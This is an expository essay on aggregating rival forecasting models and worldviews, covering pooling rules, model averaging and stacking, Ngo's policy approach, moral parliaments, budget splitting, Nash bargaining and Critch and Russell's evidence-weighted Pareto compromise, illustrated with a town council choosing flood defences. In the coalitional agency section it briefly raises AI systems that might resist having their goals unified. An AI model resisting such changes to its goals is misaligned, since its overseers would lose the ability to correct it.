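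These arguments concern people whose opinions are evidence about the world, whereas models A and B are rival hypotheses, at most one of which is true. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* makes this distinction, recommending the ordinary average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions and a geometric rule for experts' considered views. If exactly one of A and B is true and the weights are their probabilities, the linear average follows from the laws of probability. Linear pooling therefore has an epistemic justification in this case, although Dietrich and List hold that it has only a procedural one, as a fair way to represent a group.

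Forecasting records give mixed evidence about which rule works better for combining experts' forecasts. The same guide reports that its geometric rule beat the ordinary average in two large evaluations, while *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that linear pooling frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which often overfit.

### Model averaging and stacking

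Statisticians meet the council's problem whenever several models fit the same data. Their standard answer, Bayesian model averaging, is linear pooling with weights that follow Bayes' rule. In the notation of Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, the forecast of a quantity Δ after data y is

p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) × p(Mₖ | y)

The weight p(Mₖ | y) depends on the probability the model assigned to the data. If the model has unknown parameters, that probability is an average over their possible values, weighted by the prior, so the weights can be very sensitive to the prior. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1, with a prior of scale 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.

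Stacking picks the weights by how well the mixture forecasts. The statistician leaves out each observation yᵢ in turn, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the missing one. The weights are then the ones that solve

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | the other data, Mₖ) )

with no weight below zero and a total of 1.

The river example shows the difference. A and B have no parameters to fit, so leaving out a year does not change their forecasts. A mixture with weight w on A gives a low river a probability of 0.1 + 0.8w, and it scores best when that probability matches the observed share of low years. Suppose the river was low in 54 years out of a century, and model averaging starts from equal weights.

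| Method | Weight on A | Forecast of a low river | Raise the levee | Move the low quarter | Do half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | Almost 1 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Stacking | 0.55 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

There are eight more low years than high ones, so model averaging again puts the odds in favor of A at about 43 million to one, and the council raises the levee. With stacking, the council does half of each option, which is the better choice if the river is in fact low half the time.

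The two methods weight the models differently here because the true model is not among the candidates. If A were true, about 90 years in a hundred would be low, and stacking, like model averaging, would put nearly all the weight on A. When no candidate is true, model averaging eventually puts all its weight on the single model closest to the truth, if one is closest, whereas stacking searches for the closest mixture. In the standard terms, which Yao and colleagues use, a problem is M-closed when the true model is on the list. It is M-complete when the researchers have a fuller model they believe but prefer to work with simpler ones, and M-open when they know the list is wrong but cannot write down anything better.

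Based on simulations and real data, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open problems. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that stacking approaches the best Bayesian decision in M-complete problems as the data grow, but the proof doesn't extend to M-open problems, because the kind of convergence it needs is undefined there.

Stacking also has weaknesses in the river example. It needs a fair amount of data, since after a single low year it puts all the weight on A, while model averaging puts 0.9 there. Whatever the record, it cannot give a low river a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. Its weights here suit one-year forecasts. An even mixture of A and B matches a river that is low half the time, but it gives two consecutive low years a probability of 0.41 instead of the correct 0.25, which would mislead a council planning for several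 years at once. Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that includes the candidates as special cases, such as a river model with an adjustable chance of a low year, and they offer stacking for when that takes too much work.

*Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* rejects the idea that Bayesian comparison belongs only in M-closed problems, calling it "as popular as it is mistaken". A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the data. It compares their accumulated errors in predicting each observation from the earlier ones, and this comparison makes sense even if both models are false. In this sense the 43 million is sound, because model A did forecast that century better than B by that factor. But the figure doesn't make it nearly certain that rivers run low nine years in ten. Learning from data when every model may be wrong raises further problems that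 need their own decision rules.

### Ngo's case against all-things-considered credences

Ngo describes a common practice in which people estimate how accurate each worldview is, average the worldviews' credences in each claim, and act on the resulting "all-things-considered" credences. He argues that this merges beliefs too early, before people have worked out what each worldview implies they should do.

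His example is a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. One worldview implies that the student will probably get in and regret going, and the other that the student will almost certainly be turned down but would be happy there. With illustrative numbers, a cost of 1 for applying, and a student who attends if admitted:

| | Chance of admission | Value of attending | Expected value of applying |
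|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview A | 0.9 | −5 | 0.9 × (−5) − 1 = −5.5 |
| Worldview B | 0.02 | +20 | 0.02 × 20 − 1 = −0.6 |
| Separate averages | 0.46 | +7.5 | 0.46 × 7.5 − 1 = +2.45 |

Applying is the wrong choice under either worldview, but it looks right when their estimates are averaged, because the averages combine A's optimism about admission with B's optimism about MIT, and neither worldview supports both.

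The defence is that an agent can average the final expected utilities instead, which gives (−5.5 − 0.6) / 2 = −3.05. A linear pool over complete outcomes, rather than over each question separately, gives the same figure. In such a pool, admission is strong evidence for worldview A, so it raises the weight on A from 0.5 to about 0.98 and lowers the expected value of attending from 7.5 to about −4.5. Pooling each question separately makes the same error as multiplying the pooled 0.5 for each year of the river to get 0.25 for two low years.

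Ngo accepts that only the naive version makes this mistake, but he thinks most people use that version, and that averaging expected utilities "isn't very workable either". One worldview may favor cultural change as the best way to influence the future, while another favors technical research, and there is no obvious unit for comparing progress in the two. Even with a common unit, one worldview can dominate the average. Ngo mentions Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else in the calculation. Suppose a worldview with a weight of just 1% gives some act a one-in-a-million chance of producing 10 billion units of value. This adds 100 to the act's average, which is ten times the largest payoff in the council's table.

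A commenter on Ngo's essay argues that most worldviews are local. They contain strong claims about a few things and hardly any about the rest, so they rarely conflict. When they do, the commenter thinks an agent should examine why each one works rather than average them. An agent that can't do this should believe that one of the two must be wrong here and that it doesn't know which. Ngo agrees that examining why each worldview works is better when it is possible. But he has broader clashes in mind, such as one between an environmentalist and a neoliberal, where neither knows the other's subject in detail and each is confident that the details would support their own view. He adds that forming an all-things-considered credence is the kind of forced resolution the commenter objects to.

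Accuracy can also be a poor guide to usefulness. The rule "don't believe extreme claims" is right far more often than it is wrong, but the few extreme claims that are true may matter most. Suppose one such claim in a hundred is true, investigating a claim costs $1, and finding a true one is worth $500. Someone who dismisses all hundred is right 99 times but forgoes a net gain of $400. This is a reason not to weight worldviews by how often they are right, but it isn't a reason to avoid acting on credences. An agent with a well-calibrated credence of 0.01 in each claim would investigate, because it would expect to gain 0.01 × $500 − $1 = $4 per claim.

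### Normalising by variance

When worldviews have different values, averaging their expected utilities requires a conversion rate, because each worldview's utility scale is arbitrary. Variance normalisation sets this rate by rescaling each worldview's utilities over the available options to the same mean and variance, usually 0 and 1.

It does solve the problem caused by writing B's payoffs ten times larger. After rescaling, the levee, the move and half of each score 1.11, −1.31 and 0.20 under A. Under B they score −1.31, 1.11 and 0.20, whichever scale B started on. At equal weights the council again does half of each. The method also limits Pascal's mugging, because with three options, none can score above about 1.41 under any worldview, however large its payoff.

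Ngo objects that the result depends on how one lists the options. "Travel to Paris this weekend" might be one plan, or several plans with different trains and flights. The council can face the same problem. If A has a weight of 0.63 and there are three options, raising the levee scores 0.214 and narrowly beats half of each at 0.202. If moving the low quarter is then split into two plans with identical payoffs, one for spring and one for autumn, the extra entry changes both variances, and half of each wins by 0.294 to 0.281. The winner changes even though the river, the weights and everyone's values stay the same, and moving the low quarter doesn't win under either list.

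A defender could fix a standard list of options, or normalise over many possible situations rather than one. Ngo replies that it is hard to say which distribution to use, and that the result would still depend on how one divides the possibilities and the prior over them. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the case. In this example, the split moves the weight at which the council switches to the levee only from 0.625 to about 0.635.

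### Epistemic modesty

Ngo's remaining objection is that pooling leaves one's own view with little influence, because many other people's worldviews look just as trustworthy from outside. If fifty such people have a credence of 0.1 in some claim and you have 0.9, the equally weighted average is 0.116, compared with 0.1 without you. Anyone who acts on such averages will almost never make an important decision on their own judgement. Gregory Lewis accepts this conclusion, and argued in 2017 that one's own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally reliable person. Ngo's own *Epistemic modesty* (2017), written independently, made very similar points a few days later.

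Lewis's argument for averaging credences rests on symmetry. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable, and they argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam ends with a credence of 0.8 and Beatrice with 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either and should say 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 0.6 too. If Adam leans towards his own figure because of the leaf shapes, he counts the leaves twice, since they have already shaped his 0.8. Averaging also cancels errors, so the average of a hundred independent and unbiased guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of one guess. Lewis also observes that people who reject an expert consensus are more often wrong than right, including those with a good record of bold predictions.

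This is a strong case for averaging when people share their evidence, and the choice of average matters little, since geometric pooling gives Adam and Beatrice 0.62. Lewis goes further and says that they should still meet in the middle if they can exchange only their credences, but that doesn't follow. If they started from even odds and then examined different evidence, the right answer is 0.73, by the same calculation that Pettigrew and Weisberg give for the reader and the columnist. Adding more people also helps less when they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.25, no crowd can reduce the typical error below half that of one person.

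Lewis thinks deference also has a downside for communities, since nobody would discover anything if everyone only deferred. He recommends that people develop and report their own view of the evidence but bet on the average, much as the basketball analyst's critic did. Ngo doubts that communities keep people's own views separate from the averages they bet on, and fears cycles in which people defer to opinions that are themselves based on deference.

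Lewis and Ngo are partly answering different questions. Lewis's arguments concern which credence is most likely to be accurate, and they are persuasive for a single claim like the one about the oak. But a choice like the student's usually depends on several claims together and on what the outcomes are worth. Someone could be modest about each claim separately and still apply to MIT against the advice of everyone they consulted. Pooling credences over complete outcomes prevents this if the worldviews share the same variables and values. If they don't, Ngo would instead work out which policy is best according to each worldview and combine those policies.

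## Combining the models' recommendations instead of their beliefs

Worldviews with conflicting beliefs may still support almost entirely consistent policies, as Ngo told the commenter who wanted him to examine why each worldview works. An agent can therefore work out which policy each worldview supports, then combine only the policies and keep the beliefs separate. Ngo calls this the policy approach.

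### The policy approach

Ngo describes three steps. The agent first estimates how useful each worldview's advice is, based on that worldview's track record. It then identifies which decisions matter most by each worldview's standards. Finally, it combines all the advice into one policy, giving a worldview more influence over a decision if its advice is better and if the decision matters more by its standards. The student choosing whether to apply to MIT gets the right answer this way, since both worldviews advise against applying.

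Scoring models on their advice can give them very different weights from scoring them on their forecasts. In the century with 54 low years, Bayesian model averaging put almost all the weight on model A. A council that followed A and raised the levee every year would have earned 54 × 10 = 540, while one that followed B would have earned 46 × 10 = 460. A's advice was about 17% better, which hardly justifies ignoring B. Doing half of each would have earned 600, although it is not the best option under either model.

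Ngo also uses the approach to explain why people should give their own worldview more weight than those of equally trustworthy strangers. Someone who doesn't know how to apply a stranger's worldview to their own situation gets little usable advice from it, even if it is reasonable. This is a fair point about worldviews one only half understands, but it doesn't justify ignoring a doctor's clear and specific instructions.

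Researchers usually model the last step by imagining a delegate for each worldview, who wants the best policy by that worldview's standards. The delegates can vote, divide the agent's resources or bargain. Philosophers developed most of these methods for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it, but the methods also work for the two river models.

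### Voting in an imagined parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should act as an internal parliament would decide. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea by giving each theory delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Under majority voting, 70 delegates for model A would win every vote against 30 for model B. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer proportional chances voting, in which the delegates negotiate and then cast one vote each, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

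Suppose the council gives A a weight of 0.7 and the delegates make no deals. The town then raises the levee with probability 0.7 and moves the low quarter with probability 0.3. This lottery is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 by A's probabilities and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 by B's. It is wasteful, because raising the levee with probability 0.2 and otherwise doing half of each would still be worth 6.6 under A but 5.0 under B. The delegates can therefore negotiate a deal that benefits both sides. For example, if 36 of them voted for the levee and 64 for half of each, the lottery would be worth 7.08 under A and 4.2 under B.

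Newberry and Ord would then skip the lottery, because it could still select an option that almost nobody supports. The delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will follow, but the person takes the option with the most votes. For the council, that option is half of each. This is a strange result for A's delegates, who could have used their 70 votes to raise the levee if they had known the real rule. Newberry and Ord reply that one can stipulate what imagined delegates believe, and they accept that members of a real parliament would realize that there would be no lottery.

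In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her credence among four moral theories. She gives 40% to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to the view that pigs' welfare also matters but clams' doesn't, 10% to the view that all animals matter, and 20% to the view that eating pork is simply forbidden. If she followed her most probable theory, she would order pork pie. Linguine with clams has the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which has only a 30% chance of being permissible, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This outcome depends on how strongly each delegate feels about each dish, which they don't specify.

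The parliament's votes can produce cyclic preferences, a well-known defect of voting. Suppose three theories have equal weight and rank three options as X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. An agent that compares two options at a time can switch from Z to Y, from Y to X, and from X back to Z.

### Splitting the budget

If the agent is spending money, each delegate can control a share of it. Ngo recommends this for worldviews that disagree about many spending decisions, because half a budget is usually worth more than half as much as a whole one. (His post words this backwards, as if half the money were worth more than twice as much as all of it.) Spending has diminishing returns, so a delegate with half the money still buys the most valuable things and gives up only the less valuable ones.

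If value grows with the square root of spending, for instance, half the budget achieves 71% of what the whole budget would. Two delegates who split the money each get that 71%, while tossing a coin for all of it gives each an average of 50%. Returns also diminish in the river example, where half the levee and half the move are together worth 6 under both models, and a coin toss between the full projects is worth an average of 5. With increasing returns, the delegates would do better to toss the coin, for example if a levee at half its planned height stops no water.

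The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy already splits its budget like this among several worldviews it considers plausible, and calls the approach worldview diversification. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, look for a theory that would justify the practice. They say the organisation divides its credence among worldviews and allocates some resources to each, for reasons that it states somewhat imprecisely. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had earlier explored giving each moral theory resources in proportion to one's credence in it.

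Averaging expected values rarely justifies splitting resources between options. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming pills do five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If a common scale exists, a dollar for deworming is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, and a dollar for soup kitchens is worth 2.6, so the donor should give everything to deworming. The essay *The train to crazy town* suggests that going "all in" like this may suit ideal agents but is too risky for everyone else.

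A proportional split can still be a disaster. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with giraffes in one shaft, canaries in the other, and enough bricks to seal only one. Putting half the bricks in each shaft would seal neither, and all the animals would die, which every theory counts as the worst outcome. In another of their cases, a donor splits her savings between a charity that helps people have children and a charity that provides contraception, and the effects cancel out.

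### Bargaining from a fallback

Delegates who can foresee such waste would make a deal. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks out one deal. It starts from a fallback, the result if the delegates don't agree. Only options that leave each delegate at least as well off as the fallback are eligible, and the solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

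maximise (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u_A and u_B are an option's expected utilities under the two models, and d_A and d_B are those of the fallback. Suppose the council has no preference between its models, and its fallback is to toss a coin between the levee and the move. The coin toss is worth 5 under each model. Doing half of each is the best deal, because it is worth 6 under each model and its product is 1 × 1 = 1. If the council did half of each but raised the levee instead with probability 0.1, the values would be 6.3 and 5.5, and the product would fall to 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

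Nash showed that this rule is the only one that meets four conditions. Rescaling one side's utilities does not change the chosen option. No other option is better for one side without being worse for the other. Sides in identical positions get identical results. And removing an option that was not chosen does not change the choice.

The scale condition solves a problem with averaging, where rescaling one model's payoffs can change the winner. Multiplying B's payoffs by ten multiplies every Nash product by ten, so the winner stays the same. Listing the move twice doesn't change the winner either, because it adds no new combination of values, though it could change the winner under variance normalisation.

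Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, add unequal weights by raising each gain to the power of that side's weight. They also show how much depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Because the delegates are imaginary, nothing in the agent's situation fixes this fallback. It could be the proportional lottery, the worst result for each side among the Pareto-optimal options, or doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues give every delegate a proportional share of the resources as its property, so the proportional split is the fallback. For an indivisible choice, the share is a lottery ticket. They leave the weights out of the formula because the shares already reflect them.

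With a weight of 0.7 on A, these choices lead to different policies for the town:

| Rule | What the council does | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the expected utilities | Levee | 9 | 1 |
| Proportional lottery, no deals | Levee 70%, move 30% | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Weighted Nash, worst Pareto-optimal results (1 and 1) as fallback | Levee 20%, half of each 80% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Weighted Nash, proportional lottery as fallback | Levee 42%, half of each 58% | 7.27 | 3.88 |
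| Unweighted Nash, proportional lottery as fallback | Levee 36%, half of each 64% | 7.08 | 4.2 |

All three bargains avoid the waste of the plain lottery. But if 0.7 is the probability that A is true, the council should raise the levee, which is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 on average. The bargain in the third row is worth 0.7 × 6.6 + 0.3 × 5.0 = 6.12. Bargaining leaves the council about half a unit worse off here with no benefit in return, because the models share their values and the weights are probabilities. Bargaining is useful when the worldviews have no common scale, or when the weights measure the quality of advice rather than the chance of being true.

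Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find two further problems. The Nash product depends only on each option's expected utility under each theory. A donor who prefers to split her money between two charities with constant returns should therefore be just as happy to let a suitably weighted coin decide which charity gets all of it, but few people who like splitting would agree.

The other problem is that the result depends on which decisions the agent considers together. Suppose Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving $1 million to homeless people and giving it to prevent human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing but strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless but strongly opposes the killing. If she considers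 both choices at once, the Nash solution is to let the two die and fund the prevention of extinction, which scores 9 under each theory. If she considers them separately, she tosses a coin for each choice, and her average score is 0 under each theory.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should. This answers the charge that any grouping is arbitrary, but an agent still misses gains when it can't plan far enough ahead to trade one decision for another. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they call it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

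### Deals between separate budgets

Delegates with their own budgets can make several kinds of deal. The simplest is to pool their money for a project that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two delegates have $100 each and returns are constant. Each will prefer spending $200 on the shared project to spending $100 on its own favourite if it considers the shared project more than half as good per dollar. Delegates whose worldviews have very different aims will seldom find such a project.

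If two theories' favourite projects cancel out, the best compromise can be a project that is much less valuable under each theory than its own favourite. In the example of the fertility and contraception charities, each theory assigns a value of 10 to its own favourite, −10 to the other's, and 3 to malaria nets. Splitting the money evenly between the two charities is worth 0 under both theories, while spending it all on nets is worth 3 under both and is the Nash solution.

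Delegates who disagree about probabilities can also bet with each other. Suppose the housing office, which uses B, agrees to pay the levee office, which uses A, $10,000 after a low year and to receive $10,000 from it after a high one. Each office gives itself a 90% chance of winning, so each expects to gain 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $8,000. Unlike the bets with the bookmaker, this one costs the town nothing, because the money stays in its budget. The bet also shifts influence towards the model that forecasts better.

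Delegates may also want their money at different times. The levee office could borrow from the housing office for repairs before the spring flood and repay it in summer. Bets and loans both depend on the debtor paying later, when it may urgently need the money. A council that controls both budgets can enforce the agreement, but two independent donors may have to trust each other.

### Objections to the policy approach

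One of the four objections Ngo considers to his approach is that policies can be much harder to combine than credences. If one worldview recommends turning left, another recommends turning right, and the choice matters greatly to both, one side will be very unhappy. Ngo replies that real situations nearly always offer more than two options, so there is probably a compromise that gives each worldview most of what matters to it. The river example supports him, but only because half of each option is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when there are only two options and each side's fallback is the one it likes less, the weighted Nash solution is the proportional lottery, so bargaining adds little when there is no good compromise.

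Advice is also harder to score than forecasts. A worldview may offer advice for a dozen situations and the agent may meet only one of them, whereas the agent can check a dozen forecasts afterwards. Ngo would use the forecasting record as a rough guide to the quality of the advice, and give more credit for predictions that were novel and in the right direction than for exact calibration. He argues that overconfidence often leaves the ranking of options unchanged. If the river is low in 70% of years, for example, model A's 0.9 is too high, but the levee is still the best choice, at 7 against 6 for half of each. If the river is low in 55% of years, the levee is worth only 5.5, and A's overconfidence leads to the wrong choice. Ngo's argument therefore only partly succeeds, because calibration matters whenever the truth is near the point where the best choice changes.

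A worldview should perhaps have more influence over some people and situations than others, for example where its aims are unusually easy to achieve. Ngo suggests imagining that the delegates negotiate before they know which situation they will be in. They would give up influence over situations they consider unlikely or unimportant in exchange for more influence elsewhere. He leaves the details of this original position unresolved. The approach is a promising way to think about fair shares, but the agent would have to list the possible situations and estimate the probability of each. Ngo criticised variance normalisation for needing this kind of list, and he hasn't yet shown that his own method avoids the problem.

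The most serious objection is that bargaining brings back the original problem. The agent kept its worldviews apart because it couldn't understand them well enough to merge them, but skilled negotiators have to understand each other. They may also make threats. Suppose the council would otherwise toss a coin to decide which delegate chooses, and B's delegate vows that if it wins, it will choose an act worth −7 under A and 8 under B. The expected value of the fallback then drops from 5 under each worldview to 1 under A and 4.5 under B. The unweighted Nash solution now moves the quarter with probability 0.25 and does half of each otherwise, which is worth 4.75 under A and 6.75 under B. B's delegate gains from the threat, even though it would rather move the quarter than carry the threat out.

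Ngo replies that an agent that can't merge its worldviews may not reach the best possible bargain, but can still do better by combining policies than by combining beliefs. People find negotiation intuitive, and he has in mind simple deals over a few decisions, made in good faith. An individual can insist on good faith because the delegates are imaginary, but a council with real committees can't. The reply also works better for splitting a budget than for the Nash solution. Each office can spend its share of a budget without understanding the other's model, but the Nash solution needs a value for every option under every model, and the snowmelt model can't be used to value dredging the riverbed.

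### Coalitional agency

Recent work applies these ideas to what an agent is as well as how it should choose, treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with their own beliefs and goals. The essay *Coalitional agency* approaches this view by considering AI systems whose goals might become increasingly unified as they grow more intelligent, and why those systems might resist this.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when such a coalition benefits every member. They represent each member i by a probability distribution P_i over outcomes, which stands for both what the member predicts and what it favours. The utility of an outcome o to the member is log P_i(o). They chose this measure because training rewards most neural networks for giving a high log-probability to the data. A member gains from joining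 a coalition with distribution P if

Σ P(o) × log P_i(o) > Σ P_i(o) × log P_i(o)

They prove that some member must lose if there are only two outcomes and the members differ. The same is true of linear pooling with any number of outcomes, which they compare to picking a dictator at random. With three or more outcomes and geometric pooling, everyone can gain. The following illustrative numbers show how, for two members with equal weight:

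| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favourite | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Plan X | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Plan Y | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Expected utility for each member | −0.36 alone | −0.36 alone | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Geometric pooling shifts probability from the plans that the members disagree about to the one they both favour, so both members gain. But Lee and colleagues also find groups for which no set of positive weights benefits every member.

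These theorems apply to the river only with care, because the theory fits goals inside an agent better than it fits rival forecasts. Model A predicts a low river, but a council member who uses A need not want one. The river has only two outcomes, yet doing half of what each model recommends is better than a coin toss under both models, because the council's utilities come from the payoffs rather than from the probabilities.

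A coalition may also do better not to act. *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities* (Tanwisuth, 2025) proposes that an agent with several internal experts should abstain unless two tests are met. Any simplification of the experts' opinions must preserve the differences that affect the choice, and every plausible weighting of the experts must lead to almost the same choice. Suppose the council takes the act with the highest average. If it considers weights on A between 0.4 and 0.6 plausible, it can go ahead, because half of each wins throughout that range. If the plausible weights run from 0.5 to 0.8, the best act changes at 0.625, so the council should wait. This is good advice if waiting does little harm, as may be true for a system that can refer a question to a person. For the town, waiting means another year with the old levee and an occupied low quarter, and the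 council has to compare that with its other options.

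## Changing each model's influence as evidence arrives

A Nash bargain or a proportional lottery fixes each model's influence before the agent learns more. If one model then forecasts much better than the other, the agent may want to give it more influence. Bayes' rule already does this for the council's river models, which share the same values. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that an efficient compromise between parties with different values must follow a similar rule. Machine learning researchers have also developed rules for reweighting advisers that work even if none of them is right.

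### Harsanyi's theorem and the cake

Suppose a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that this result assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. In practice, much disagreement is about facts, since people who all want peace and prosperity still differ over how to get them.

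Critch and Russell apply the idea to a machine that acts for two parties. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, each judging by its own beliefs. When the parties have the same beliefs, the machine can follow such a policy by maximising the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights.

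Their example shows how this fails when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob have a robot that will look at a cake and then divide it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot could split the cake equally whatever its colour, which is worth 20 to each. Or it could give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this bet by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his.

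No robot with fixed weights would carry out the bet if it looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum, with weight r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob. Giving the cake to Alice scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and sharing it scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot therefore gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, shares it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, sharing ties with giving everything to Bob, so the robot could choose between them by colour, but Alice would still never get more than half. At exactly 2/3, sharing ties with giving everything to Alice, and Bob would never get more than half.

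### Why the weights have to move

Critch and Russell's proof covers any number of rounds of observing and acting. The two parties may have different probabilities and utilities, but they agree on which acts and observations are possible. The machine remembers everything it has seen and done, and it can choose a policy at random at the start.

The first step is geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its value to Alice by her beliefs on one axis and its value to Bob by his on the other. Because the machine can toss a coin between any two policies, it can also reach every point on the line between them, so the points fill a convex polygon. A policy on the polygon's outer edge, where neither party can gain without the other losing, must maximise

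w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

for some weights that are not negative and sum to 1. E₁ is an average by Alice's probabilities and E₂ an average by Bob's. These weights are fixed, but they apply to whole policies judged in advance, so they don't yet show what the machine should do once it has seen something.

The next step, the mixture lemma, reduces the two-party problem to a single-agent problem. It uses an imaginary world that begins with a hidden coin toss. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the one to maximise. Otherwise, it works as Bob believes and his is the one to maximise. A policy's expected utility in this world equals the weighted sum above. A Pareto-optimal policy for the two parties is therefore optimal for a single agent that doesn't know the result of the toss.

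Such an agent does best by choosing, after each observation, the act with the highest expected utility given everything it has seen. It never sees the coin, but it can infer how the coin fell by Bayes' rule. The probability that party j's side came up is proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations | acts)

and the agent should choose the act that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations | acts) × E₁[U₁ | history, act] + w₂ × P₂(observations | acts) × E₂[U₂ | history, act]

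The formula therefore multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party's model assigned to what the machine observed. It takes the machine's own acts as given, so a party gains no weight for predicting them. If the two parties have the same beliefs, these probabilities are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the scores for Alice and Bob are swapped. The robot carries out the bet for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11, or about 0.18 and 0.82.

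If one party's weight is zero, the machine may choose a policy that is not Pareto-optimal in the usual sense. For example, if Bob's weight is zero, it may pick either of two policies that are equally good for Alice, even if one is worse for Bob. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) avoids this problem by using a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless some other policy is better for both parties.

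### One agent that is unsure which worldview is real

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) offers two ways to understand the result. In the first, the machine settles bets between the parties, and its policy is Pareto-optimal once it includes every bet that both would want. The levee and housing offices could make such bets with their own budgets. If they were Kelly bettors, who stake the share of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of that wealth, their shares of the money would match the weights from Bayes' rule exactly. If each office starts with $50 and a market between them sets the prices, each stakes $40, the levee office on a low river and the housing office on a high one. After a low year the levee office has $90 and the housing office $10, so their shares are the same 0.9 and 0.1 that Bayes' rule gives to models A and B. *Learning Performance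 of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that this match holds for any number of Kelly bettors.

In Critch's other interpretation, the machine is one Bayesian agent that is unsure which worldview, including its values, is correct. For this agent, a red cake is evidence that Alice's utility function is the right one. Neither Alice nor Bob has to believe this, and Critch admits that many people would call it a mistake to infer what ought to be from what is. He suggests that someone who approximately follows such a compromise might feel they had answered a moral question by observing the world.

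Errors about facts can therefore have a large effect on whose values the town serves. On a river that is low half the time, the weights keep swinging between near-certainty in A and near-certainty in B. If A and B came with different values, the town would spend long periods serving one party and almost entirely ignoring the other, even though neither model describes the river correctly.

### Starting weights, private evidence and broken promises

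The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto-optimal, but Bob would have no reason to agree to it. The parties still have to bargain over the weights, and Critch notes that neither should end up worse off than it would be without an agreement.

The scale of each party's utilities also matters, because multiplying B's payoffs by ten has the same effect as giving B ten times as much weight relative to A. Evidence can outweigh a difference in scale, since each low year multiplies the odds on A by nine. If the council starts from equal weights but writes B's payoffs ten times larger, it will move the quarter at first, do half of each after one low year, and raise the levee after two.

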